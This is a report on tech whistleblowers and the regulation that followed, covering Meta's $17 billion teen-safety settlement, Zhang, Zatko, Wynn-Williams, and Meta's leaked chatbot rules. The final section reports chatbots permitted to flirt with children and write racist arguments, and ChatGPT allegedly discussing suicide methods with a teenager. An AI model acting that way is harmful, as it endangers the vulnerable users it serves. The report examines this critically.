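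Internal documents are especially useful for proving deception, as Haugen's lawyers had recognised. They also help plaintiffs answer a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. A teenager generally cannot sue Instagram over another user's post that encouraged her to starve herself. The states argued that their case was about Meta's own conduct, including its statements about safety and its choice of features such as notifications and image filters. Internal research could show that Meta's staff discussed a feature's effects separately from any particular post.

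Meta replied that arranging and recommending posts is what publishers do, so Section 230 covers those features too. In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted part of this argument, ruling that the law barred some of the complaints about design but letting the deception claims proceed. Meta lost a bid for judgment without a trial in June 2026, and a federal appeals court dismissed its appeal over Section 230 in August, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that courts in Massachusetts had already let a similar claim go ahead.

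### Arturo Béjar

Arturo Béjar led an engineering team responsible for user safety at Facebook until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances there. He worked on a survey that asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days, and about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances. He sent findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate. Béjar himself testified to the Senate in November 2023, two weeks after the states sued.

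Meta's regular public reports gave much lower figures because they estimated the share of views that went to posts breaking the company's rules. For several kinds of harmful content, this was well under 1 per cent. The states argued that Meta misled parents by publishing those figures while withholding the survey. Meta answered, correctly, that the two measured different things, but a parent deciding whether to allow Instagram would want to know how often children have bad experiences, which the public reports did not show. The survey was also better evidence than the slide about one in three girls, since it asked teenagers only what had happened to them.

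Béjar, who had left Meta five years earlier, testified in Oakland on the second day of the trial. He told the jury that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 25 August and defended the company's progress on safety and privacy. Lawyers asked him about his team's efforts to "limit" his access to data on teenagers' safety, according to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*. Meta settled the next day, so the jury never had to decide how much weight to give Béjar's opinion.

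More broadly, Meta argued in its defence that it had worked on child safety for years. It often pointed to Teen Accounts, introduced in 2024, which give under-18s stricter settings by default. Béjar and academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools in 2025 and found that only eight worked as advertised without significant limitations. Meta called their report misleading.

### The virtual reality researchers

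In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on the company's virtual reality headsets. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They said that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, and sometimes block, research on children's safety in virtual reality so that the company would have less evidence of harm on file. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. He said a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

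Meta said the group had put together a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. It added that any deletion would have been to comply with laws on children's data. That is a plausible reason for deleting a recording of a young child, but not for lawyers editing the wording of research reports. The number of approved studies doesn't address the accusation either, since the researchers complained about what lawyers removed or prevented.

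These disclosures came too late to prompt the states' lawsuits, which also concerned different products. They were more relevant to whether Meta could keep its lawyers' advice secret. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC's own case against Meta ordered the company to hand over messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers. She held that the messages fell under an exception to lawyer-client confidentiality for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had destroyed any findings. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the Oakland settlement, she also raised concerns about how Meta was handling lawyer-client confidentiality, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

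### The trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles

Meta had lost two jury trials in March 2026, one of them in a case brought by New Mexico. The state relied partly on evidence that did not come from leaks. Investigators had opened accounts posing as children, and the accounts received sexual material and approaches from adults. Meta said it openly warned users that some harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that the state had quoted its documents selectively. The jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August the court also ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people. EPIC described the total as a judgment of nearly $1 billion.

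In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. She had to prove that the products contributed to her illness. Meta argued that her problems came from difficulties at home and had begun before she used social media. The jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to the NE Herald, which cited the BBC. Meta's share was $4.2 million. The verdict is weak evidence of how the products affect the average teenager, because jurors were judging one person's history. But it was costly for Meta because thousands of similar claims were pending.

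In the federal litigation, a Kentucky school district settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube before its case reached a jury. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts. The Oakland trial was a greater risk to Meta than either of those cases because it involved 29 states and Zuckerberg was due to testify.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta reached the main agreement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas signed a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Some reports included Texas, so they gave a total of $18 billion and counted 52 attorneys general. Florida, which had helped lead the investigation, and New Mexico did not join. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the main deal on 26 August, the day the parties announced it.

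The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the restrictions on accounts of users under 18. Some become stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar terms:

| | Initial terms | If rivals adopt similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
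| Total payments to the states | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. Meta must also stop notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers can choose a feed that does not use their personal data to select posts. Parents get more supervision tools, and Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The agreement also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, the conduct Haugen's documents did most to expose.

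Meta has a year to introduce "age assurance", which means estimating or checking users' ages well enough to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, data and internal documents. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would probably not see the audit data because the states must keep the reports confidential. The auditor will report annually for five years, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*. Meta's obligations last ten years, according to AEI, a free-market think tank.

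Béjar called the settlement a milestone but said it left serious problems unsolved. He wanted it to require Meta to show, by an independent measure, that harm to young people had fallen. Under the current terms, Meta could meet every deadline without showing this.

### The payments that depend on rivals

The states will receive the guaranteed $12 billion over ten years. That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments. They could do so through their own settlement, a new law or verified voluntary compliance. The condition can also fail if a new app attracts at least five million teenagers who use it for 30 minutes a day over four months.

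Meta argued that restrictions on one company would not protect teenagers who could switch to another app. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta published an open letter to its rivals on the day of the settlement. Meta's argument is reasonable, and OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also said he wanted to change the whole industry. But Meta would also benefit commercially if its competitors lost as much of teenagers' time as it did.

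The arrangement gives the states a financial interest in how they deal with other companies. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok made a similar deal a month later, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. An attorney general who thinks the evidence against TikTok is weak or the terms are too lenient now has a reason to settle anyway.

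Civil liberties groups objected to the restrictions themselves. In Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the deal would make age checks part of using social media. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes other critics who thought some terms would be unconstitutional if a law imposed them. A company can agree to limits that the government could not force on it, so the states obtained rules on which Congress was still deadlocked. The drawback is that no court has tested these rules and no legislature has debated them.

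New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the deal weaker than what his state had obtained, according to Fortune (2026). The amounts support his view, since California will get between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, while New Mexico, with about a twentieth of the population, won nearly $1 billion in court. However, Meta can still overturn a judgment on appeal, a chance it gave up in the settlement.

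### Leaked papers and court-ordered documents

The states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery, according to EPIC. Some of the most damaging material was new. Court filings made public in November 2023 alleged that Zuckerberg had overruled executives who wanted to ban filters imitating cosmetic surgery. Meta said it already banned filters that directly promoted such surgery. Filings from 2025 in the related private lawsuits described the unpublished study of people who gave up Facebook for a week. They also cited a former Instagram safety chief, who testified that an account could break the rules on sexual solicitation 16 times before Meta suspended it. Meta accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

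The settlement terms have mixed origins. The ban on cosmetic surgery filters matches evidence from discovery. Meta had already tested hiding like counts in Project Daisy, an unsuccessful experiment described in Haugen's documents. The time limits resemble earlier state laws, such as Virginia's 2025 default limit of one hour a day for under-16s and New York's 2024 restriction on overnight notifications to minors.

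Haugen's disclosure therefore supplied only a small part of the final evidence, but it very likely caused the investigation that produced the rest. The attorneys general cited the leaked research when they opened the investigation, and before the leak they had only written letters. They might eventually have sued without it. Private lawsuits were multiplying from 2022, though many of those also drew on her documents, and New Mexico showed that a state could collect evidence with decoy accounts. The claim about data from under-13s did not depend on her disclosure. A case built on those sources would probably have come later and focused on sexual exploitation and children's data, with less about what Meta knew of teenagers' mental health.

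## Disclosures that brought hearings but little regulation

Besides the whistleblowers in the Cambridge Analytica and Facebook documents cases, three other insiders at social media companies testified to legislators, but little regulation followed. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, described how politicians used fake accounts on Facebook to manipulate their own citizens. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security, accused the company of breaking a federal order. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, wrote a memoir and testified about the company's attempts to enter China. Meta has since used private arbitration to restrict what she can say.

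### Sophie Zhang and fake political support

Zhang worked at Facebook from 2018 to September 2020, on a team that dealt with fake likes, comments and shares. The team worked mostly on commercial spam, but Zhang also looked for political uses of this fake activity and found them in about 25 countries, including Honduras, Azerbaijan, India and Ukraine.

Many of these operations relied on a gap in Facebook's rules. The company allowed each person only one account, but an account could run many Pages, which are meant for businesses and organisations. One person could give hundreds of Pages human names and photographs, then use them to like and comment as if they were people. The person who managed the official page of the Honduran president, Juan Orlando Hernández, controlled several hundred of these Pages. Zhang found that 78 per cent of the likes on Hernández's posts during part of mid-2018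 were fake. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used thousands of Pages to harass the opposition.

Facebook confirmed the most important findings by acting on them. It removed the Honduran network in July 2019, about 11 months after Zhang reported it, and the Azerbaijani one in October 2020, after more than a year. Her evidence did not show whether fake likes had changed any votes. Zhang blamed the delays on haphazard management and concern for public relations, not malice. Facebook disagreed with her account of its priorities and pointed out that it had taken down more than 100 such networks. But one of its vice-presidents had said the company would concentrate its limited staff on Western democracies and on operations by countries such as Russia and Iran.

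Facebook dismissed Zhang for poor performance. She turned down $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement, and on her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo for her colleagues. BuzzFeed News published extracts that month, and the *Guardian* ran a series based on her documents in April 2021.

Zhang testified in October 2021 to the British committee reviewing the draft Online Safety Bill, a week before Haugen. She told it that Facebook's executives had a conflict of interest because they had to stay on good terms with political leaders while setting the rules for them. She also gave documents to an American law enforcement agency, but no public case is known to have followed. An Indian parliamentary committee wanted to hear her but needed the Speaker's permission, which Zhang said in 2022 it had never received. The governments of Honduras and Azerbaijan could have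 investigated, but they had benefited from the activity she reported.

Britain later required platforms to act against foreign interference, including state-backed disinformation. That rule had other origins, chiefly concern about Russia, and it does not cover a president who inflates his apparent popularity at home. The clearest results of Zhang's work were Facebook's own removals, though the Azerbaijani network was active again by mid-2021.

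### Peiter Zatko and Twitter's security

Twitter hired Zatko, a well-known hacker who uses the name "Mudge", in November 2020. Four months earlier, a 17-year-old and his accomplices had tricked Twitter employees and taken over the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and Elon Musk. Twitter dismissed Zatko in January 2022. In July, his lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, which had also represented Haugen, sent complaints to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. The *Washington Post* and CNN published the story in August.

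Zatko alleged that about half of Twitter's staff could access its live systems and user data, and that the company kept poor records of what they did there. He said that roughly 30 per cent of employees' laptops blocked automatic security updates, that managers had given the board misleading reports, and that the Indian government had forced Twitter to employ one of its agents.

These claims mattered legally because of a 2011 FTC order. Hackers had twice gained administrative control of Twitter in 2009, and the company had settled the resulting case by agreeing not to mislead users about security and to run a proper security programme. Zatko alleged that it had never complied. The FTC could therefore seek money for a breach without any new law, much as it could with Facebook before that company's $5 billion penalty.

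Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and that his account was full of inaccuracies. It said engineers needed a business reason to access live systems, and that automated checks blocked laptops running outdated software. Other evidence partly supports Zatko. Two weeks before the story appeared, a jury had convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up users' personal details. In January 2023, the *Washington Post* reported a complaint from a second insider, who said engineers could still post from any user's account. Neither case concerns Zatko's claim about India, for which he made little evidence public.

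At a Senate hearing on 13 September 2022, Zatko said that the FTC let companies evaluate themselves and that Twitter feared the French data protection regulator more than the FTC. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called at the hearing for a new technology regulator. In 2023, he and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create one, but it never came to a vote. The French and Irish regulators said they were looking into Zatko's claims, but neither has announced a finding on them.

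By then Twitter was suing Musk to make him complete a $44 billion purchase he was trying to abandon. Musk's main excuse was that Twitter had undercounted fake accounts. Much of the coverage therefore focused on Zatko's brief remarks about fake accounts, for which his evidence was weak. A judge let Musk add Zatko's security claims to his case, but Musk bought the company in October, before the trial, so no court ever tested those claims.

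Musk soon dismissed about half the staff, and the heads of security, privacy and compliance resigned. The FTC said it was watching with "deep concern" and sent the company hundreds of demands for information, which Republicans in the House of Representatives called harassment. In 2023 a judge refused to release the company, now called X, from its obligations under an FTC order. The following year the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems, and that long-serving employees had prevented it because of the FTC's order. This benefit came from the order rather than from Zatko's disclosure. His disclosure also did not lead to the $150 million that Twitter paid in May 2022 for using security phone numbers to target advertising, because the parties settled that case before he filed his complaints.

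No regulator is known to have penalised Twitter or X for the failures Zatko described. Despite Twitter's criticism of his competence, the US government hired him, first at its cybersecurity agency and then as chief information officer of DARPA, the defence research agency.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Facebook's plans for China

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's international policy from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. She sent a 78-page report to the SEC in April 2024, and her memoir, *Careless People*, appeared in March 2025. On 9 April she told a Senate subcommittee that she had seen the company "repeatedly undermine US national security" to build an $18 billion business in China (quoted in Whistleblower Network News).

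Her central claim was that Facebook had been willing to censor content and share users' data to enter China. According to press reports on her documents, a member of Facebook's privacy staff proposed in 2014 to give the Chinese government access to Chinese users' data, including data from Hong Kong. The company also developed a censorship system in which a "chief editor" could remove posts and shut down the whole site during unrest. She accused Facebook of misleading Congress about these plans. Her book also covered hate speech in Myanmar, sexual harassment by executives, and beauty ads aimed at teenage girls who had just deleted a selfie.

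Meta replied that its former interest in China was no secret and that it had never launched the service. It called the book "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims" in a statement quoted in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026). The documents are good evidence of what Facebook considered and built, but much weaker evidence that it handed over data, because it abandoned the project. The *New York Times* had already reported the censorship tool in 2016. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, formerly Meta's head of policy in Bangladesh, praised the memoir but wrote that Wynn-Williams passed over her own indifference to warnings from outside the United States.

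### The arbitration order

In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court, usually because an earlier contract requires it. Wynn-Williams signed such a contract when she left Facebook in September 2017. It forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts her payout at $780,000.

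Meta began arbitration on 7 March 2025, days before the book came out. An emergency arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March, which Wynn-Williams did not attend. Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges in *Complaint* that Meta sent notice to an email address it knew she no longer used. The next day, the arbitrator ordered her to stop criticising the company and promoting the book, and to retract earlier criticism where she could. He ruled that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He made no order against the publisher, Macmillan, which had argued that her contract did not bind it, according to Babu (2025) in *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee*.

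The order applies whether or not Wynn-Williams's statements are true, and she notes that the arbitrator made no findings about the book's content. Meta's spokesman was therefore wrong to claim that the ruling "affirms" that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published". The main advantage of a non-disparagement agreement for a company is that truth is no defence to a claim that someone broke it, whereas truth is a defence to a claim of defamation, which Meta has not brought.

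Despite the order, the book reached first place on the *New York Times* bestseller list, helped by publicity about Meta's efforts to suppress it. The order did more to cut Wynn-Williams off from legislators. She says the arbitrator suggested on 31 March that she could not hold "informal discussions with legislators" in America or Europe, because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. She testified to the Senate nine days later, and Meta would not tell a reporter whether it would seek a penalty. Wynn-Williams says she has turned down invitations, including some from the British and European parliaments.

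Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the 2017 agreement. In March 2026 it asked a second arbitrator for a further $1,500 for each breach of the emergency order, after Wynn-Williams spoke in Britain about AI and digital warfare. She says she never mentioned Meta or the book at these events, and that the company sent people to watch and photograph her. In May she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking. Meta asked for more sanctions, partly because the other panellists had criticised it, according to PPC Land. Nearly all these details come from her lawyers. The amounts are what Meta has claimed, and in a September 2025 report quoted by Slashdot, the company said she had not yet had to pay anything.

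### Her lawsuit against Meta

Wynn-Williams sued in a California federal court in June 2026 to overturn the order and cancel the 2017 agreement. She argues that the order violates the First Amendment because no court could have imposed such an order before deciding whether her speech was lawful. But the First Amendment restrains the government, and people can usually sign away their right to criticise a private company, which Meta says she did for a large sum.

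She also argues that Meta gave up its right to enforce the agreement. In 2018 the company said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and in 2022 it told shareholders that its employment agreements did not prevent staff from discussing workplace conduct. These statements support her argument more for the chapters on harassment than for those on China.

Another argument relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people avoid arbitration in disputes about sexual harassment. In *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025), Bloomberg Law reported that a judge had refused to apply the law to another former Meta employee because he had not adequately alleged harassment. Wynn-Williams's allegations are much more specific, but the court would still have to accept that a dispute over a wide-ranging memoir relates to them.

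A judge heard arguments on 20 August, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. No decision from either had been reported by early December. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*, published on 2 December, still described her as subject to the order.

Her disclosure has had some smaller effects. A Senate investigations subcommittee cited the book when it opened an inquiry into Facebook's plans for China. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta whether its severance agreements illegally discouraged reports to the SEC. Her own agreement barred her from collecting money from a claim brought by a government agency. The SEC has fined other companies for making employees give up whistleblower awards, but it has announced no such case against Meta.

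In Britain, the MP Louise Haigh cited Wynn-Williams in September 2025 while supporting limits on non-disclosure agreements (RNZ, 2025). Wynn-Williams's case did not produce those limits. The government had already tabled its amendment by 10 July, according to *Public Sector*, a minister's written answer (Madders, 2025). *End for the NDAs which protected Harvey Weinstein* (Index on Censorship, 2026) credits Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to Weinstein who had campaigned on the issue since 2017. The amendment covers harassment and discrimination but not dangerous products.

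Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Wynn-Williams asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to apply the ban to agreements already signed. She argued that employees of AI companies also need protection from contracts that silence them.

### Explanations for the weak effects

The best explanation for why Zhang's disclosures brought little regulation is that the harm occurred in other countries. The fake accounts did not affect the voters of the politicians who could have helped her. The Facebook documents of 2021 support this explanation, because they also described serious failures abroad, but American senators paid more attention to teenagers at home. The explanation fits Wynn-Williams's case less well, because she alleged that China threatened Americans' data, a subject on which both parties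 are willing to act. It does not fit Zatko's case, because any weakness in Twitter's security also affected its American users.

The lack of a draft law only partly explains why these disclosures led to little regulation. Britain and the EU both had bills in progress when Zhang testified, but these mainly protected their own residents. Zatko's disclosures did not require a new law because the FTC already had an order to enforce. A Justice Department rule restricting bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China addressed part of the problem Wynn-Williams raised, and it took effect the day before she testified.

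Musk's purchase of Twitter probably did the most to weaken Zatko's disclosure. It removed the executives Zatko had accused and gave the FTC a more urgent subject, though Twitter's legal obligations remained. An investigation of past security failures became a dispute about Musk's conduct, on which Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides. The FTC might have done little anyway, because it had settled with Twitter only two months before Zatko filed his complaints, and proving his claims would have required a long technical inquiry.

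Facebook and Twitter said they had dismissed the three whistleblowers for poor performance. This gave officials a reason for caution but does not convincingly explain the lack of regulation. Facebook had confirmed Zhang's main findings, and senators treated Zatko and Wynn-Williams as credible witnesses. Doubts about a witness matter more in an enforcement case, where a company's lawyers can cross-examine the witness.

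Contracts restricting what whistleblowers could say do not explain every case either. Zhang refused to sign one. Zatko reportedly accepted a settlement of about $7 million that limited what he could say in public but left him free to speak to Congress and regulators. Wynn-Williams faced much tighter limits, and her 2017 agreement may have done the most damage before the arbitration, since she says it deterred her from speaking publicly for years. The usual five-year limit for prosecuting any false statements in Mark Zuckerberg's first testimony to Congress, in April 2018, expired a year before she went to the SEC. The agreement does not fully explain her delay, because federal rules already protected her right to report to the SEC.

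Wynn-Williams's audience had also heard many of her claims before. The main facts about Cambridge Analytica had likewise been in print for more than two years when Christopher Wylie came forward, yet his disclosures drew a strong response. But Facebook was still operating under an FTC order in 2018, and regulators could punish it for recent conduct. By 2025 the China project had been over for years, and she had no comparable violation to report to regulators.

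## Meta's leaked chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Within a month a US senator had opened an inquiry, 44 attorneys general had written to the industry, and the FTC had ordered seven companies to provide information. That October California enacted a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people use for continuing social conversation. It enacted a much stricter one in September 2026. However, parents were suing AI companies over their children's deaths in the same months, and California's legislators cited those deaths far more than the leak.

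### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters report, the standards defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

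The rules set a minimum standard and did not describe ideal replies. They let a chatbot tell children they were physically attractive, and listed a compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old as an acceptable example. They forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a living person if the story carried a disclaimer.

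Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it in early August, the company removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. It is hard to see how three departments could have missed such an error. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it refused to share the new version.

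Reuters did not name its source. Its reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had worked with Frances Haugen when he was at the *Wall Street Journal*. Because Meta authenticated the document, it was sufficient evidence without a witness, and the company had no former employee whose work record or motives it could attack. But nobody could tell legislators who had written the passages or whether colleagues had objected.

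The document also could not show how often chatbots had such conversations. Horwitz had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would discuss sex with underage users, and PPC Land described celebrity-voiced chatbots that engaged in sexual role play with accounts labelled as belonging to minors. The leak added proof that the company had approved some of this behaviour in writing.

### The first reactions

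The next day, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, told Mark Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records and hand over documents (Hawley, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). His investigation would cover possible crimes against children and whether Meta had misled the public, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025). Other senators wrote to Meta on 19 August.

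On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Quartz, they came from 42 states and two territories and said the "recent revelations" about Meta had given them an opportunity to raise their concerns. They warned that companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025).

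By the end of the month, Meta had announced it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or sexual subjects with teenagers, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*.

On 11 September, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, approved the characters that chatbots play, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law.

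Hawley held a hearing on 16 September where parents of teenagers who had died testified. Zuckerberg declined an invitation to appear. Two days later Hawley demanded documents from other companies too (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Meta gave him some material.

Senators then introduced two federal bills. In late September, Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. Neither bill is known to have become law.

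### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) described such lawsuits as part of the background to the FTC's inquiry.

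The Raine family sued 12 days after the Reuters report and one day after the attorneys general sent their letter, so the family's lawsuit could not have prompted the letter or Hawley's inquiry. Garcia's lawsuit was already ten months old. The attorneys general did cite earlier lawsuits, but the leak very likely explains why they wrote when they did.

The leak's influence on the FTC is less clear. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, gave his reasons for supporting the study, citing first Raine's death, then press reports about sexual conversations, and then Meta's rules. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, did not cite the leaked document. She cited articles from April and May 2025, including reports that employees might have warned their companies about the risk to young users, and her April and June speeches calling for a study. The FTC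 might therefore have ordered the study anyway, though the leak and the Raine lawsuit probably brought the vote forward.

### California's SB 243

State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by 28 votes to 5 on 3 June, ten weeks before the leak. The July version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), would have required operators to follow a protocol when users expressed suicidal thoughts, remind users every three hours that the chatbot was not human, avoid reward techniques that encourage heavier use, and submit to independent audits. Padilla argued for the bill by describing Setzer's death.

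Padilla did not change his argument much after the leak. On 27 August his office released a letter to his fellow legislators about Raine and Setzer that did not mention Meta's rules (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). He used Raine's death to argue that the bill must cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as those sold as companions.

Amendments on 4 September then significantly narrowed the bill's requirements, removed the audits and exempted some products, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025). Haworth (2025) responded in *SB 243* by withdrawing the support of the campaign group Tech Oversight California. She objected to exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and to protections for minors that applied only when a company knew a user's age. The group estimated that technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million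 on lobbying in the first six months of the session, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

The same amendments added a clause on sexual content, a subject missing from the July summary. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The timing suggests that the leak may have prompted this clause, but the clause does not forbid some of what the leaked rules allowed, such as flirting with a child in text or praising an eight-year-old's body. Legislators also had another reason to add it, since Setzer's mother had alleged that his conversations were highly sexualised.

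Both houses passed the final version by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* credits both Raine's death and the Meta documents with drawing public attention to the bill. That is plausible, and the attention may have made a veto less likely. But the statement on the signing from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, mentions Setzer, Raine and the FTC inquiry but not the leak. SB 243 would probably have passed without the leak, which did not stop legislators from weakening the bill.

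Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit interactions with them. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban on such chatbots for young people, and promised to work on another in 2026. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on industry pressure in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

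### SB 1119, or Adam's Law

Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected that OpenAI was helping to write its own regulations, and the sponsors halted the campaign. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), legislators based the new bill on the measure's framework. A proposed ballot measure had also helped to produce the state's 2018 privacy law.

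SB 1119 restored the independent audits that legislators had cut from SB 243. Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, estimate users' ages from a signal sent by their devices, and apply default time limits that only a parent can change. Families can sue over some violations. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It was one of 13 child online safety bills in his package, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

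Unlike SB 243, the law makes operators liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role play with children. No other provision in either law matches the conduct Meta had permitted as closely. The committee's summary of the June version listed obscene material and sexual abuse material, but not romantic role play. The committee suggested that the bill's author consider a New York bill, based on AB 1064, to meet requests for a ban on simulated intimacy. Padilla's office also traces the final list of harmful outputs to AB 1064. The leak may have made romantic role play a more familiar concern, but the wording can be traced more clearly to these bills.

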